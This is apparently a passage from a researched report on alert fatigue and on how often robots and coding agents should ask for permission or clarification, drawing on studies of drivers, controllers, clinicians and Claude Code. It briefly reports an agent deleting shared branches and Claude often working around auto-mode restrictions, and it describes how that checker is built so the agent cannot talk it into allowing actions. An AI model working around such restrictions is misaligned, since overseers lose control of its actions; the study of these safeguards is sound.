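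When the amber border was missing, people stepped in more often, both when the vehicle needed help (p = .004) and when it didn't (p = .002). The researchers had expected people to miss more of the vehicles that needed help. People seem to have taken the border as a sign that the vehicle had detected that it had stopped and was handling the situation, and its absence as a sign that something was wrong. The border therefore prevented some unnecessary interventions, but also some that the vehicles needed. One weakness of this comparison is that the border was missing only in a vehicle's last event of the session, when people may have been readier to act for other reasons.

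Explicit requests for help had a much clearer effect than border colour. When a vehicle's message included a request, participants helped 92% of the time, and when it didn't, they left the vehicle alone 94% of the time. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely they were to step in, whether or not it needed help. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average and gave the operator nothing new to look at. Several participants said an update on the passengers or a camera inside the vehicle would have shown them that nothing was wrong.

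## When do operators switch a system off or stop reading its requests?

The remote operators in Bogg and Birrell's experiment answered nearly every explicit request for help, but they only had to do so for the length of the experiment. Somebody who lives or works with a system for months may get tired of its requests and switch it off, ignore it, or answer the requests without reading them.

Switching a system off is easier to observe than ignoring it, because the setting is either on or off, though the setting doesn't show who chose it or why. To find out whether people ignore a system that is still on, researchers have to match each message with what the person did next. Even then, someone who did nothing may have missed the message, judged it false, or already dealt with the problem.

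Answering requests without reading them is the hardest behavior to detect, because in the record it looks the same as cooperation. If an operator approves 200 requests in a row, they may all have been sensible, or the operator may have stopped reading after the tenth. Researchers can test for this by planting requests that should be refused, or by checking whether answers arrive sooner than anyone could have read the question.

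The three responses also differ in how dangerous they are. If the owner of the kitchen robot switches it off, they have to clear the table themselves. If they ignore it, the robot waits, still holding the bowl. If they say yes without listening, the robot may put a metal bowl in the microwave even though it asked first.

### Crying wolf

People who have heard many false alarms may respond slowly to a real one, or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

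Train crews and airline pilots disabled or ignored alarms long before anyone sold household robots. Parasuraman and Riley discuss cases on trains. In January 1987, a Conrail crew ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and 16 people died. Investigators found duct tape over the whistle that should have alerted the crew to the signals. The crew had also been smoking marijuana, so the tape was not the only cause. Airline pilots neglected early versions of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns a crew about nearby aircraft, because they thought it raised too many alarms.

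Cases like these can't show how much of the neglect was due to false alarms. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared false alarms with failures to give an alarm when one was needed. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range, which it did in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials.

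One group of students had no help with the gauge. The other three groups had an automated aid that spoke when it detected a failure. The aid was always right for one of these groups. For the other two, it was right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told those students which kind of mistake to expect.

| Aid | Alerts | False alerts | Failures missed by the aid | Average time to report a failure | Accuracy (*d′*) |
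|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Always right | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 72 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

The last column gives *d′*, which measures how well students told failures from safe readings. It is the z-score of the proportion of failures they reported minus the z-score of the proportion of safe readings they wrongly reported as failures. A score of zero means they did no better than guessing.

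False alarms did more harm than misses. Students whose aid gave false alarms were slower and less accurate than students whose aid missed four failures out of five, and they also did worse than students with no aid. Switching off the aid that gave false alarms would have been sensible, so it would not have counted as disuse.

In this experiment, the cry-wolf effect was mostly a delay. The students still responded to 93% of the true alerts, compared with 96% among students whose aid was always right, but they took 1.69 seconds instead of 0.41, apparently because they looked at the gauge first.

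Students with the perfect aid probably reacted to the voice alone, without reading, because they responded in less than half the time that unaided students took to notice a failure. This did no harm, because the aid was never wrong. Students with the false-alarm aid agreed with 35% of its false alarms, even though they knew to expect them. Some may have answered without checking, but others may have misread the gauge, which the researchers had deliberately made hard to read.

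False alarms seemed to affect the joystick task too. Before any failure or alert in a trial, tracking error averaged 243 with the false-alarm aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid, although that difference was not significant. In the other two groups, the average was no higher than 131. This is strange because the false-alarm aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid alerted them. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole aid as error-prone. They did not measure trust, so their explanation is a guess.

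Dixon and colleagues also suggest that the alerts were disruptive simply because there were so many. The false-alarm aid spoke 72 times in 40 minutes, nine times as often as the miss-prone aid. An alert came in nine trials out of ten, so students may have kept glancing at the gauge in expectation of the next one. The researchers doubted this, because looking ahead should have made responses faster. But if the number of alerts was disruptive for some other reason, a system that spoke as often might cause similar disruption even if it was always right.

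### Do air traffic controllers ignore their alerts?

About 44% of the false-alarm aid's alerts were false (32 out of 72). The proportion is almost the same in US air traffic control, where software issues a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 495 of these alerts and judged 45% to be false.

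The proportion of false alerts varied between control centres, from 28% to 58%, which let the researchers look for the cry-wolf effect they expected. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came.

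The controllers probably behaved differently from the students mainly because they were already watching the aircraft, so an alert was a second check on a situation they understood, whereas the students had to look away from one task to check another. An operator who is busy with photographs while a robot explores a tunnel is more like the students.

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009) compared only five centres, so it could have missed a modest effect. Every centre also had many false alerts. If controllers become wary once a quarter of alerts are false, and no warier after that, comparing these centres would not reveal it.

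Other studies of air traffic controllers show that a lack of response can be misleading. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that most of the alerts it examined got no response, and that many were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at the centres that handle high-altitude traffic were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. Because they based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, the figures are useful for judging the alerts but can't show that nuisance alerts cause people to stop responding.

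False alerts can be far more common than this. In part of West Africa's upper airspace, reviewers judged all but two of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). Even there, ignoring the alerts would be a bad policy. If checking an alert takes ten seconds, controllers would spend about 26 minutes on checks for each genuine alert, which is little time to spend on preventing a collision. The same ratio of needless to useful questions would be unreasonable for a robot that asks which drawer the forks belong in.

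### What drivers leave switched on

Unlike controllers, drivers can often turn off alerts they are fed up with. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, has sent researchers to dealerships to check the settings of cars that owners bring in for service. The researchers chose systems that keep their last setting when the engine stops, so they could see what the driver had left on.

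In an early study of 184 Hondas with both collision and lane-departure warnings, all but one had the collision warning on, but only a third had the lane warning on, ITS International reported. Nearly all the drivers who had the lane warning off kept the collision warning on, so they can't have been objecting to alerts in general. Most lane warnings sound when a car crosses a marking without its turn signal on. Many drivers don't signal consistently, so the system often warns them about something they are doing on purpose.

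Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018), in *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, found much the same in a larger sample. In 2016, 51% of 983 cars from nine manufacturers had their lane systems on, compared with at least 90% for the other safety systems they checked. Drivers who had the lane system off were more likely to find its warnings distracting and unnecessary. Higher-mileage cars were less likely to have it on. The researchers saw each car only once, so this could mean that drivers gradually lost patience, or that high-mileage cars had different systems or different drivers.

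By 2023, drivers were leaving lane systems on much more often. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, found them on in 87% of cars, with a range of 56% to 99% between manufacturers. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) gives several reasons for the increase, including that more manufacturers now use a vibration in the seat or steering wheel instead of a sound. In 2016, vibrating warnings were already on more often than audible ones (54% of cars versus 46%), according to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*.

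In 2016, most of the systems only gave warnings, but by 2023, 99% of the cars could also steer themselves back towards the lane. Some of the increase may have come from replacing an alert with an action. Drivers also now often have to find the off switch in a menu instead of pressing a button. Cox told IIHS that the new designs were "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". The settings don't show how much each change contributed, and some drivers may leave the system on because they can't find the switch rather than because they like it.

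The difference between visual and audible alerts is even larger for speed warnings. Cox and colleagues found visual speed warnings on in 71% of cars that had them, but audible ones in only 14%. Drivers didn't necessarily turn the sound off in the other 86%. IIHS recommends that manufacturers deliver cars with speed warnings on, which suggests that some cars arrive with them off, and Reagan and colleagues had found that drivers leave most optional settings as they came from the factory.

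Surveys about what people would put up with call for caution, because agreeing to a warning sound is easier than hearing it every day. More than 60% of American drivers in a 2025 survey said they would accept a system that warned them about speeding with both sounds and visual signals, according to IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026).

### Speed warnings in Europe

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which works out the speed limit from road signs, maps or both and reacts when the driver exceeds it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets manufacturers choose a sound, a vibration, haptic feedback or automatic speed control. The sound and vibration options start with a visual warning. Drivers can switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time they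 start the car.

A driver who dislikes the system therefore has to switch it off again on every trip. This also means that researchers can't learn much from inspecting parked cars. The regulation instead requires manufacturers to report how much of the time or distance people drive with the system on, separately for each type of feedback, and how long drivers wait before switching it off. These figures would be very useful for comparing types of warning, but most public evidence so far comes from surveys.

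While the regulation was still a draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked the European Commission to remove the audible option to make the system acceptable to drivers. The Commission acknowledged that its consultation had raised questions about how annoying the sound would be, but kept the option.

In January 2025, Which?, a British consumer organisation, surveyed 1,561 car owners and found that 46% of people with speed assistance and 42% of people with lane keeping switched the feature off at least some of the time. Britain had not adopted the EU rules, but most cars there use the same software. Dagens PS's *För mycket "pling och plong" i nya bilar* describes a survey by the research company Uscale in which just over a quarter of 4,553 German drivers switched speed assistance off.

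Truck drivers seem to mind the speed system less than the lane system. In a German survey of more than 500 of them, 16% turned off speed assistance and 56% turned off lane keeping (ETSC, *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey*, 2026). More than half said that frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracted or annoyed them. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the 46% for British car owners and the 16% for German truck drivers aren't directly comparable.

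Safety experts often explain these figures as a loss of trust. Doyle (2026), in *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them*, reports tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses cars for insurers. The tests did find that speed assistance makes a lot of mistakes. EU approval requires a system to show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance driven. An MG ZS that Thatcham tested passed this standard with 91.3% but handled only 74.3% of speed limit changes correctly, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The best car, a BMW i5, scored 98.4% by distance and 90.3% by changes.

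Drivers are most likely to notice the system when the limit changes. On a trip with twelve changes, the MG would get about three wrong and the BMW about one. A driver could therefore justifiably rate the MG's system much lower than its official score.

But Thatcham tested cars rather than drivers' opinions, and the surveys suggest other reasons for switching off speed assistance. Drivers may not want to hear a warning even if they believe it is accurate. Most of the people who told Which? they had disabled speed assistance felt they didn't need it. Of the German drivers who switched it off, 79% blamed the repeated warning sounds, even though about eight in ten of all those surveyed were satisfied with driver assistance overall.

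Distrust may explain more of the objections to lane keeping, since a car that steers when it shouldn't can cause an accident. Half of the people who told Which? that they turned it off found it dangerous, annoying or distracting, but that figure combines danger, a reason for distrust, with two kinds of nuisance. FIA European Bureau's *Assessment of ADAS and DCAS* (2026), which describes a survey of more than 13,500 motoring club members, reports that many drivers considered lane keeping and speed assistance less reliable than adaptive cruise control, and used them less. Drivers may have used these systems less because they trusted them less, or those who found a system irritating may have rated it poorly on everything.

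Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has responded by testing speed assistance more thoroughly. Until 2025, it used a 100-kilometre route. In 2026, it began driving each model more than 2,000 kilometres across at least three countries, according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*. Matthew Avery, its director of strategy, wants to get rid of unnecessary sounds. Euro NCAP has been collecting data on false warnings and unwanted interventions during 2026, Dagens PS reports, and it aims to include real-traffic performance in its ratings from 2029.

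*EU wants to introduce system that automatically slows speeding cars* (Jacobs) describes a possible system, being explored by the European Commission, that would reduce engine power instead of giving drivers a warning they can ignore. Drivers could still override it in an emergency. This would solve the problem of ignored warnings, but if the system misread a sign, it would slow the car instead of just annoying the driver. The Commission says the idea is still exploratory, and 2030 is the most commonly mentioned start date.

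### Reminders in clinics and security centres

Doctors' records software shows them many messages that they can override but not switch off, such as warnings about a drug or reminders that a patient is due for a test. The reminders are more like a robot's requests than a lane warning is, because they ask for a particular action.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied several years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians. They wanted to know whether alert fatigue, the tendency to disregard alerts after receiving too many, comes from having too much to process at once or from gradually getting used to a message.

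The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same appointment. If that drop compounds, a reminder that arrives with three others is about a third as likely to be accepted as one that arrives alone. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. But clinicians with more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline over time.

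The clinicians responded less when messages came together, or when they had already seen the same message about the same patient. They did not seem to wear out over the months, so "fatigue" is a slightly misleading name. For a robot, these findings would suggest that four questions in one minute are worse than four spread over a day, and that repeating a question someone has declined to answer is particularly unwise.

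The study was observational, however. Patients who trigger many reminders tend to be sicker, and their doctors may have more urgent things to do than follow each one. A doctor may also reject a repeated reminder because they read it carefully the first time and decided against it. The records don't show whether a doctor did this or rejected the reminder without reading it.

Analysts in security operations centres, who look for signs of cyberattacks on an organisation's computers, have a similar problem. Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) review research on it in *Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres*. The analysts receive many alerts, and a large share of them are false. Because these two conditions usually occur together, it is hard to tell from security centres which one causes alert fatigue.

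### Does the evidence about alerts apply to questions?

Most of the research on alerts has the same difficulty. A system that catches all *T* real problems and raises *F* false alarms gives *T* + *F* alerts, so adding false alarms also increases the number of alerts. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the perfect aid gave 40 alerts and the false-alarm aid gave 72. To get 72 alerts with no false ones, the researchers would have needed 72 real failures, which would have made the task harder. They suggest adding other attention-grabbing events so that every group has the same number of interruptions, but they did not test this.

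Robots that ask too much have the same two faults: they ask more often, and a smaller share of their questions are useful. The learned alerts that Jiang and colleagues tested were both fewer and more often useful, so either change could explain why operators' workload fell. Ancker and colleagues come closer to separating the two, because they found lower acceptance both with more reminders and with a larger share of repeats.

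People may also find it harder to recognise an unnecessary question than a false alarm. If a robot reports a fire and there isn't one, the owner can tell that the alarm was false. If it asks which bowl to move, the owner can't see whether it would have chosen correctly without asking. Owners may assume the question was necessary, which would make a cry-wolf effect weaker for questions. But owners who think the answer was obvious may resent a question that the robot needed to ask.

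Ignoring a question can also be more disruptive than ignoring an alert. A driver who disregards a lane warning keeps driving, but a robot that has stopped to ask a question won't finish the job until somebody answers, so even an owner who is sick of its questions has a reason to respond. They might answer carelessly to get the robot moving again, or switch it off and do the job themselves. People might therefore ignore frequent questions less than frequent alerts, but give more careless answers and switch the system off more often. This is a prediction, since none of these studies compared the two.

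As of late 2026, no published study appears to show operators switching off a robot because it asked too much. The nearest evidence comes from a product-search program tested by Zou and colleagues. Some people ended a search because they were tired of answering, but that doesn't show they stopped using the program altogether. People teaching the robot Simon skipped some of its questions but continued the lesson. The flight-simulator experiment with an impatient adviser measured trust and performance, not whether people would have turned the adviser off. Users of coding agents can turn on automatic approval, which stops many of the requests while the agent keeps working.

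The lack of evidence may be due more to the design of the experiments than to people's patience. Most participants spend an hour or less with a robot, and many are paid to stay until the end. Researchers also can't observe participants switching a robot off if the experiment doesn't let them. A better test would put robots in people's homes for several months and randomly vary how often the robots ask questions, while keeping their success rate the same. The researchers would record when owners changed the settings, and regularly measure trust and annoyance separately.

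Such a study should let owners silence the questions without turning off the robot. Drivers seem to make this kind of distinction when they can. Many keep a visual speed warning on with the sound off, and nearly all the Honda drivers kept their collision warning even if they rejected the lane warning. If owners can stop a robot's questions only by switching it off, some who would have been happy with a quieter robot will probably switch it off.

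## Do people tire of AI agents that ask for permission and clarification?

A coding agent is an AI model that works inside a developer's project, where it can edit files and run commands. Its users can turn off its requests and let it keep working, which a kitchen robot might not allow. The most detailed figures on how people respond to these requests come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a coding agent called Claude Code.

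### Two ways for an agent to ask

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of an agent that a developer told to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the developer's own computer and some on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the shared branches and issued a command to delete them.

Either a clarifying question about which branches the developer meant or an approval prompt showing the delete command could have prevented this. The model can ask the question only if it detects that it is unsure, but the product shows the prompt by rule, however confident the model is.

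Under its original default settings, Claude Code asks before changing a file or running most commands, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). A few harmless commands run without a prompt. Users can tell the agent to stop asking about a type of command, or turn the prompts off. These settings don't affect the model's own questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most common reasons Claude stops to consult the user. Nearly half of the stops were in effect clarifying questions, with 35% offering a choice between approaches and 13% concerning a vague or incomplete request. Another third were closer to requests for help, with 21% seeking test results or diagnostic information and 12% seeking missing passwords or other access. Only 11% sought approval or confirmation before an action. The percentages are approximate because Claude classified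 the stops, from a sample of 500,000 turns. A turn is the work between a user's instruction and the next stop.

### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic also found that among people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

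Claude asked more questions as tasks got harder. Anthropic reports in its main text that Claude asks questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In its summary, Anthropic instead compares Claude's questions on the most complex tasks with how often people interrupt Claude on those tasks, and again reports that Claude asks more than twice as often. Both can be true, but press accounts differ on which comparison Anthropic made. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the comparison with the simplest tasks, while others give the one with human interruptions.

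Neither comparison shows that the questions were good. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask about things it doesn't need to know.

Automatic approval could be rising because people come to trust Claude, tire of the prompts, or find another way to supervise it. Anthropic mentions a gradual build-up of trust but puts most weight on a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, which explains why automatic approvals and interruptions both rise. Fatigue alone doesn't explain this, because people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less.

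However, some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Users who see a permission prompt can object by refusing it, but with prompts off they have to interrupt, so the interruption rate could rise even if people watched no more closely than before. Many interruptions also had little to do with supervision. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

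Anthropic reports the rates of automatic approval and interruption separately, so we can't tell whether the people who approve everything automatically are also the ones who interrupt. People who dislike the agent presumably give up long before their 750th session, so the remaining users would look more trusting even if nobody's opinion had changed.

Trust probably plays some part. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It makes sense to supervise an agent less when it fails less. Approving hundreds of steps one at a time is also impractical. In other companies' products built on Claude, Anthropic estimates that a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

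Anthropic recorded what people did but did not ask them how much they trusted Claude. Users who turn on automatic approval are relying on Claude, but they might do it because the prompts annoy them. A randomised study like the one suggested for household robots could separate trust from fatigue. If people who got more prompts turned them off sooner but trusted Claude as much as people who got fewer, fatigue would be the better explanation.

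### Do people read the prompts?

When Anthropic described how it had built an alternative to approval prompts, users were accepting 93% of the prompts. By August 2026 they were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

If one command in 200 is dangerous, even a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 99.5% of commands, so these rates don't show how many people read the prompts. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, so they are willing to refuse some requests. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a command, since a developer may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way.

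Anthropic ran a better test by planting a request that people ought to refuse. Its 1,053 professional testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automatic checker, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

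| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six commands that the checker missed. If both had reviewed every command, the share caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might catch more of what the checker misses if they saw only a few doubtful commands instead of a long series of routine ones.

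Testers seem to have paid less attention as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence that people tire of approval prompts. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

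Fatigue also explains only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Some may already have had the habit of approving commands in their own work. Others may have read the command and not recognised the danger, or not cared, since they were in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Developers protecting a real project would probably do better than 13.6%. But these testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

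Anthropic found a similar pattern when it examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. When users approved actions themselves, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained a seriously harmful action that nobody had explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose how to supervise the agent, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

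Many people avoid permission prompts instead of answering them. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Some of these rules allow more than they appear to. A rule that lets an agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything, because the agent can write the program itself.

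People kept using the agent, so none of this is disuse. Like drivers who turn off lane warnings, they lost a safeguard, but they also gave the system more freedom. Annoying requests can therefore increase reliance without increasing trust.

### Replacing most of the prompts

One way to reduce permission prompts is to limit what the agent can do. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a sandbox in which Claude can change only the files in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. Claude can run commands there without asking, and it asks the user only when it tries to reach something outside the sandbox. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut the number of prompts by 84%.

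Users have to configure a sandbox for each new thing they want the agent to do, and work that needs wider access to the network or the computer can't be done in one. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a different approach in March, in which software decides whether to approve each action.

Auto mode immediately allows harmless actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A fast filter checks everything else and either allows or blocks it, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a slower check reasons about the action before deciding whether to allow it. Both checks use the user's messages and the commands, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't persuade them to allow an action.

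In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone would have blocked about 850 of every 10,000 harmless actions. Adding the slower check reduced this to about 40, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, in a set of 52 that Claude had really attempted. With so few cases, the true rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of evading the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user. These requests are rarer than routine prompts, and users can learn more about the agent from them. Replacing prompts also creates the opposite risk, that an agent will continue when it should stop. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had often worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

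In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic had conceded in the earlier account that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. The experiment with the testers suggests that few people do this, at least among those paid to work on someone else's code.

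### What developers tell their models about asking

A setting determines when an agent asks for approval, but whether it asks a clarifying question depends on the model's judgement. Developers try to shape that judgement through training and published guidelines.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, tells Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also lists asking questions "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among the faults that make Claude annoying and less useful. It sets no limit on the number of questions, and its objection does not concern trust.

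*Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026 about its guidelines, says that in agentic work the model should fill in missing details itself while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". The version of the Model Spec then in force (OpenAI, 2025) told the model to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

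OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI's general approach to asking probably hasn't changed much. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

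The two companies' guidelines would probably lead to the same behaviour for the old branches. The agent should ask before it deletes anything colleagues share, because the instruction is unclear and a mistake could be hard to undo. If it needs a name for a temporary file, it should pick one without asking. Both companies leave the difficult cases in between for the model to decide.

A product can also push a model towards acting rather than asking. *The Silent Guessing Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the built-in instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, favour carrying on without the user. Vaughan also blames training that rewards models more for finishing tasks than for settling what the user meant.

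### Do clarifying questions improve the work?

Tests with deliberately vague instructions suggest that coding models have asked too few questions. *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that most models started writing code too early on one such test, ClarifyCodeBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29 rounds of questions per task, or about one for every three tasks. Better reasoning improved GPT-5's code but did little to help it notice ambiguous instructions. Stronger models released since then may ask more.

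An agent that guesses instead of asking can fail at the task. By Vaughan's reading of the results on another benchmark, AMBIG-SWE, an agent that guesses solves roughly 20 percentage points fewer tasks than one that can ask. This gap applies only when the instructions leave out something important. Asking as freely about clear instructions would take up people's time without solving any more tasks.

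Models also differ in how much information they get from each question. Vaughan (2026) describes ClarEval, which scores how well a model's questions cover the information it needs and how many rounds they take. GPT-5-Coder averaged 1.5 rounds, while Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.4 for similar coverage. A developer could therefore cut the rounds of questions by more than a third and still get similar coverage.

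An agent that codes well may still be poor at asking questions. Across models, scores with and without the chance to ask questions had a correlation of only 0.32, so one score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. A developer who chooses an agent for the quality of its code may get one that seldom notices when an instruction is incomplete.

These benchmarks score code and questions, so they don't measure whether people tire of answering. The closest evidence from real people comes from two studies. In Zheng and colleagues' study, a chat assistant's two questions raised satisfaction but made no significant difference to trust. In Oh and colleagues' study, participants only read about an agent's requests. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies how often a coding agent questions real developers and measures their trust in it.

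When an agent asks may matter as much as how often it asks. Codex has a mode for scheduled and background jobs in which it can't ask anything, so it has to guess whenever an instruction is unclear. By January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code had passed 45 minutes. If the user has gone to do something else, a question halfway through such a stretch could leave the agent idle until they come back.

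One solution is to settle the important choices before the work starts, while the user is still there. Claude Code can write a plan for the user to approve or reject. Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends this when the approach is uncertain or the change affects several files, and advises against it for tasks such as fixing a typo, where planning takes more effort than it saves.

Plans also involve decisions that people tend to make themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that people usually made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This may partly explain why users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of approval prompts. Users already care about the choices in a plan, but most approval prompts require them to check a technical step they had meant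 to delegate.

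## How can a robot work out whether a question is worth asking?

Developers mostly rely on a coding agent's model to determine when an instruction is unclear enough to need a question. They can also make the decision explicit by having the system compare the likely benefits of asking with the drawbacks. Eric Horvitz set out this approach in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), a paper about software that shares control of a task with its user. He proposed that the software estimate how likely the user is to have a particular goal, then act, ask or do nothing, depending on which has the highest expected value.

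### The basic rule

A simplified version needs four numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the robot's guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *r* the share of such errors that an answer would prevent, and *c* the cost of the question. A robot that guesses loses *pL* on average. A robot that asks loses *c*, plus *p*(1 − *r*)*L* from the errors that the answer fails to prevent. Asking is therefore better when

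*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose both bowls on the kitchen table are safe to heat, but only one contains the owner's soup. The robot has a 20% chance of picking the wrong one, a mistake that would take 60 seconds to fix, and asking the owner would prevent 90% of these mistakes. Asking therefore saves an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 60 = 10.8 seconds of fixing mistakes. If the owner is idle and can answer in 7 seconds, the question is worth asking. If the owner is on the phone and the interruption takes 25 seconds, including the time to pick up the conversation again, the robot should guess.

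Dividing *c* by *rL* gives the chance of error above which a question is worth asking. In this example, that threshold is 13% when the owner is idle and 46% when they are on the phone. It is much lower when mistakes are serious. If the wrong bowl would ruin a microwave that takes the owner three hours' work to replace, the robot should interrupt the phone call even if its chance of guessing wrong is only about 1 in 390.

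The rule leaves out mistaken answers. Suppose the distracted owner names the wrong bowl in 5% of the cases where the robot would have guessed correctly. That adds 0.8 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.4 seconds of rework to the average question, so the saving falls from 10.8 seconds to 8.4.

If each question also lowers the owner's trust, *c* has to include the consequences. Suppose the robot would save its owner another 50 hours of work before it wears out, and each question adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that the owner gives up on it. Fifty hours is 180,000 seconds, so this adds 18 seconds to *c* for every question. For the 7-second question, *c* rises to 25 seconds, and the question is no longer worth asking. If the added chance is 1 in 100,000, *c* rises by only 1.8 seconds and the question is still worth asking.

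No existing experiment could distinguish these two cases. Many studies of requests had fewer than 200 participants, who spent an hour or less with the system, and the results conflict on whether a question lowers trust at all. Researchers would also have to find out how much a given fall in trust shortens the time people keep a robot, which is difficult because people sometimes switch off systems they trust. A wrong guess can lower trust too, so *L* and *c* both need a trust term. For now, an engineer who adds a trust penalty to *c* has to make up the number, and a large enough penalty would stop the robot from asking any questions.

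### From a model's confidence to a question

The chance of error is also hard to estimate. A language model can give a confidence score for each possible action, but it is often confident and wrong. To deal with this, Ren and colleagues used a statistical method called conformal prediction, which checks the model's scores against examples with known answers.

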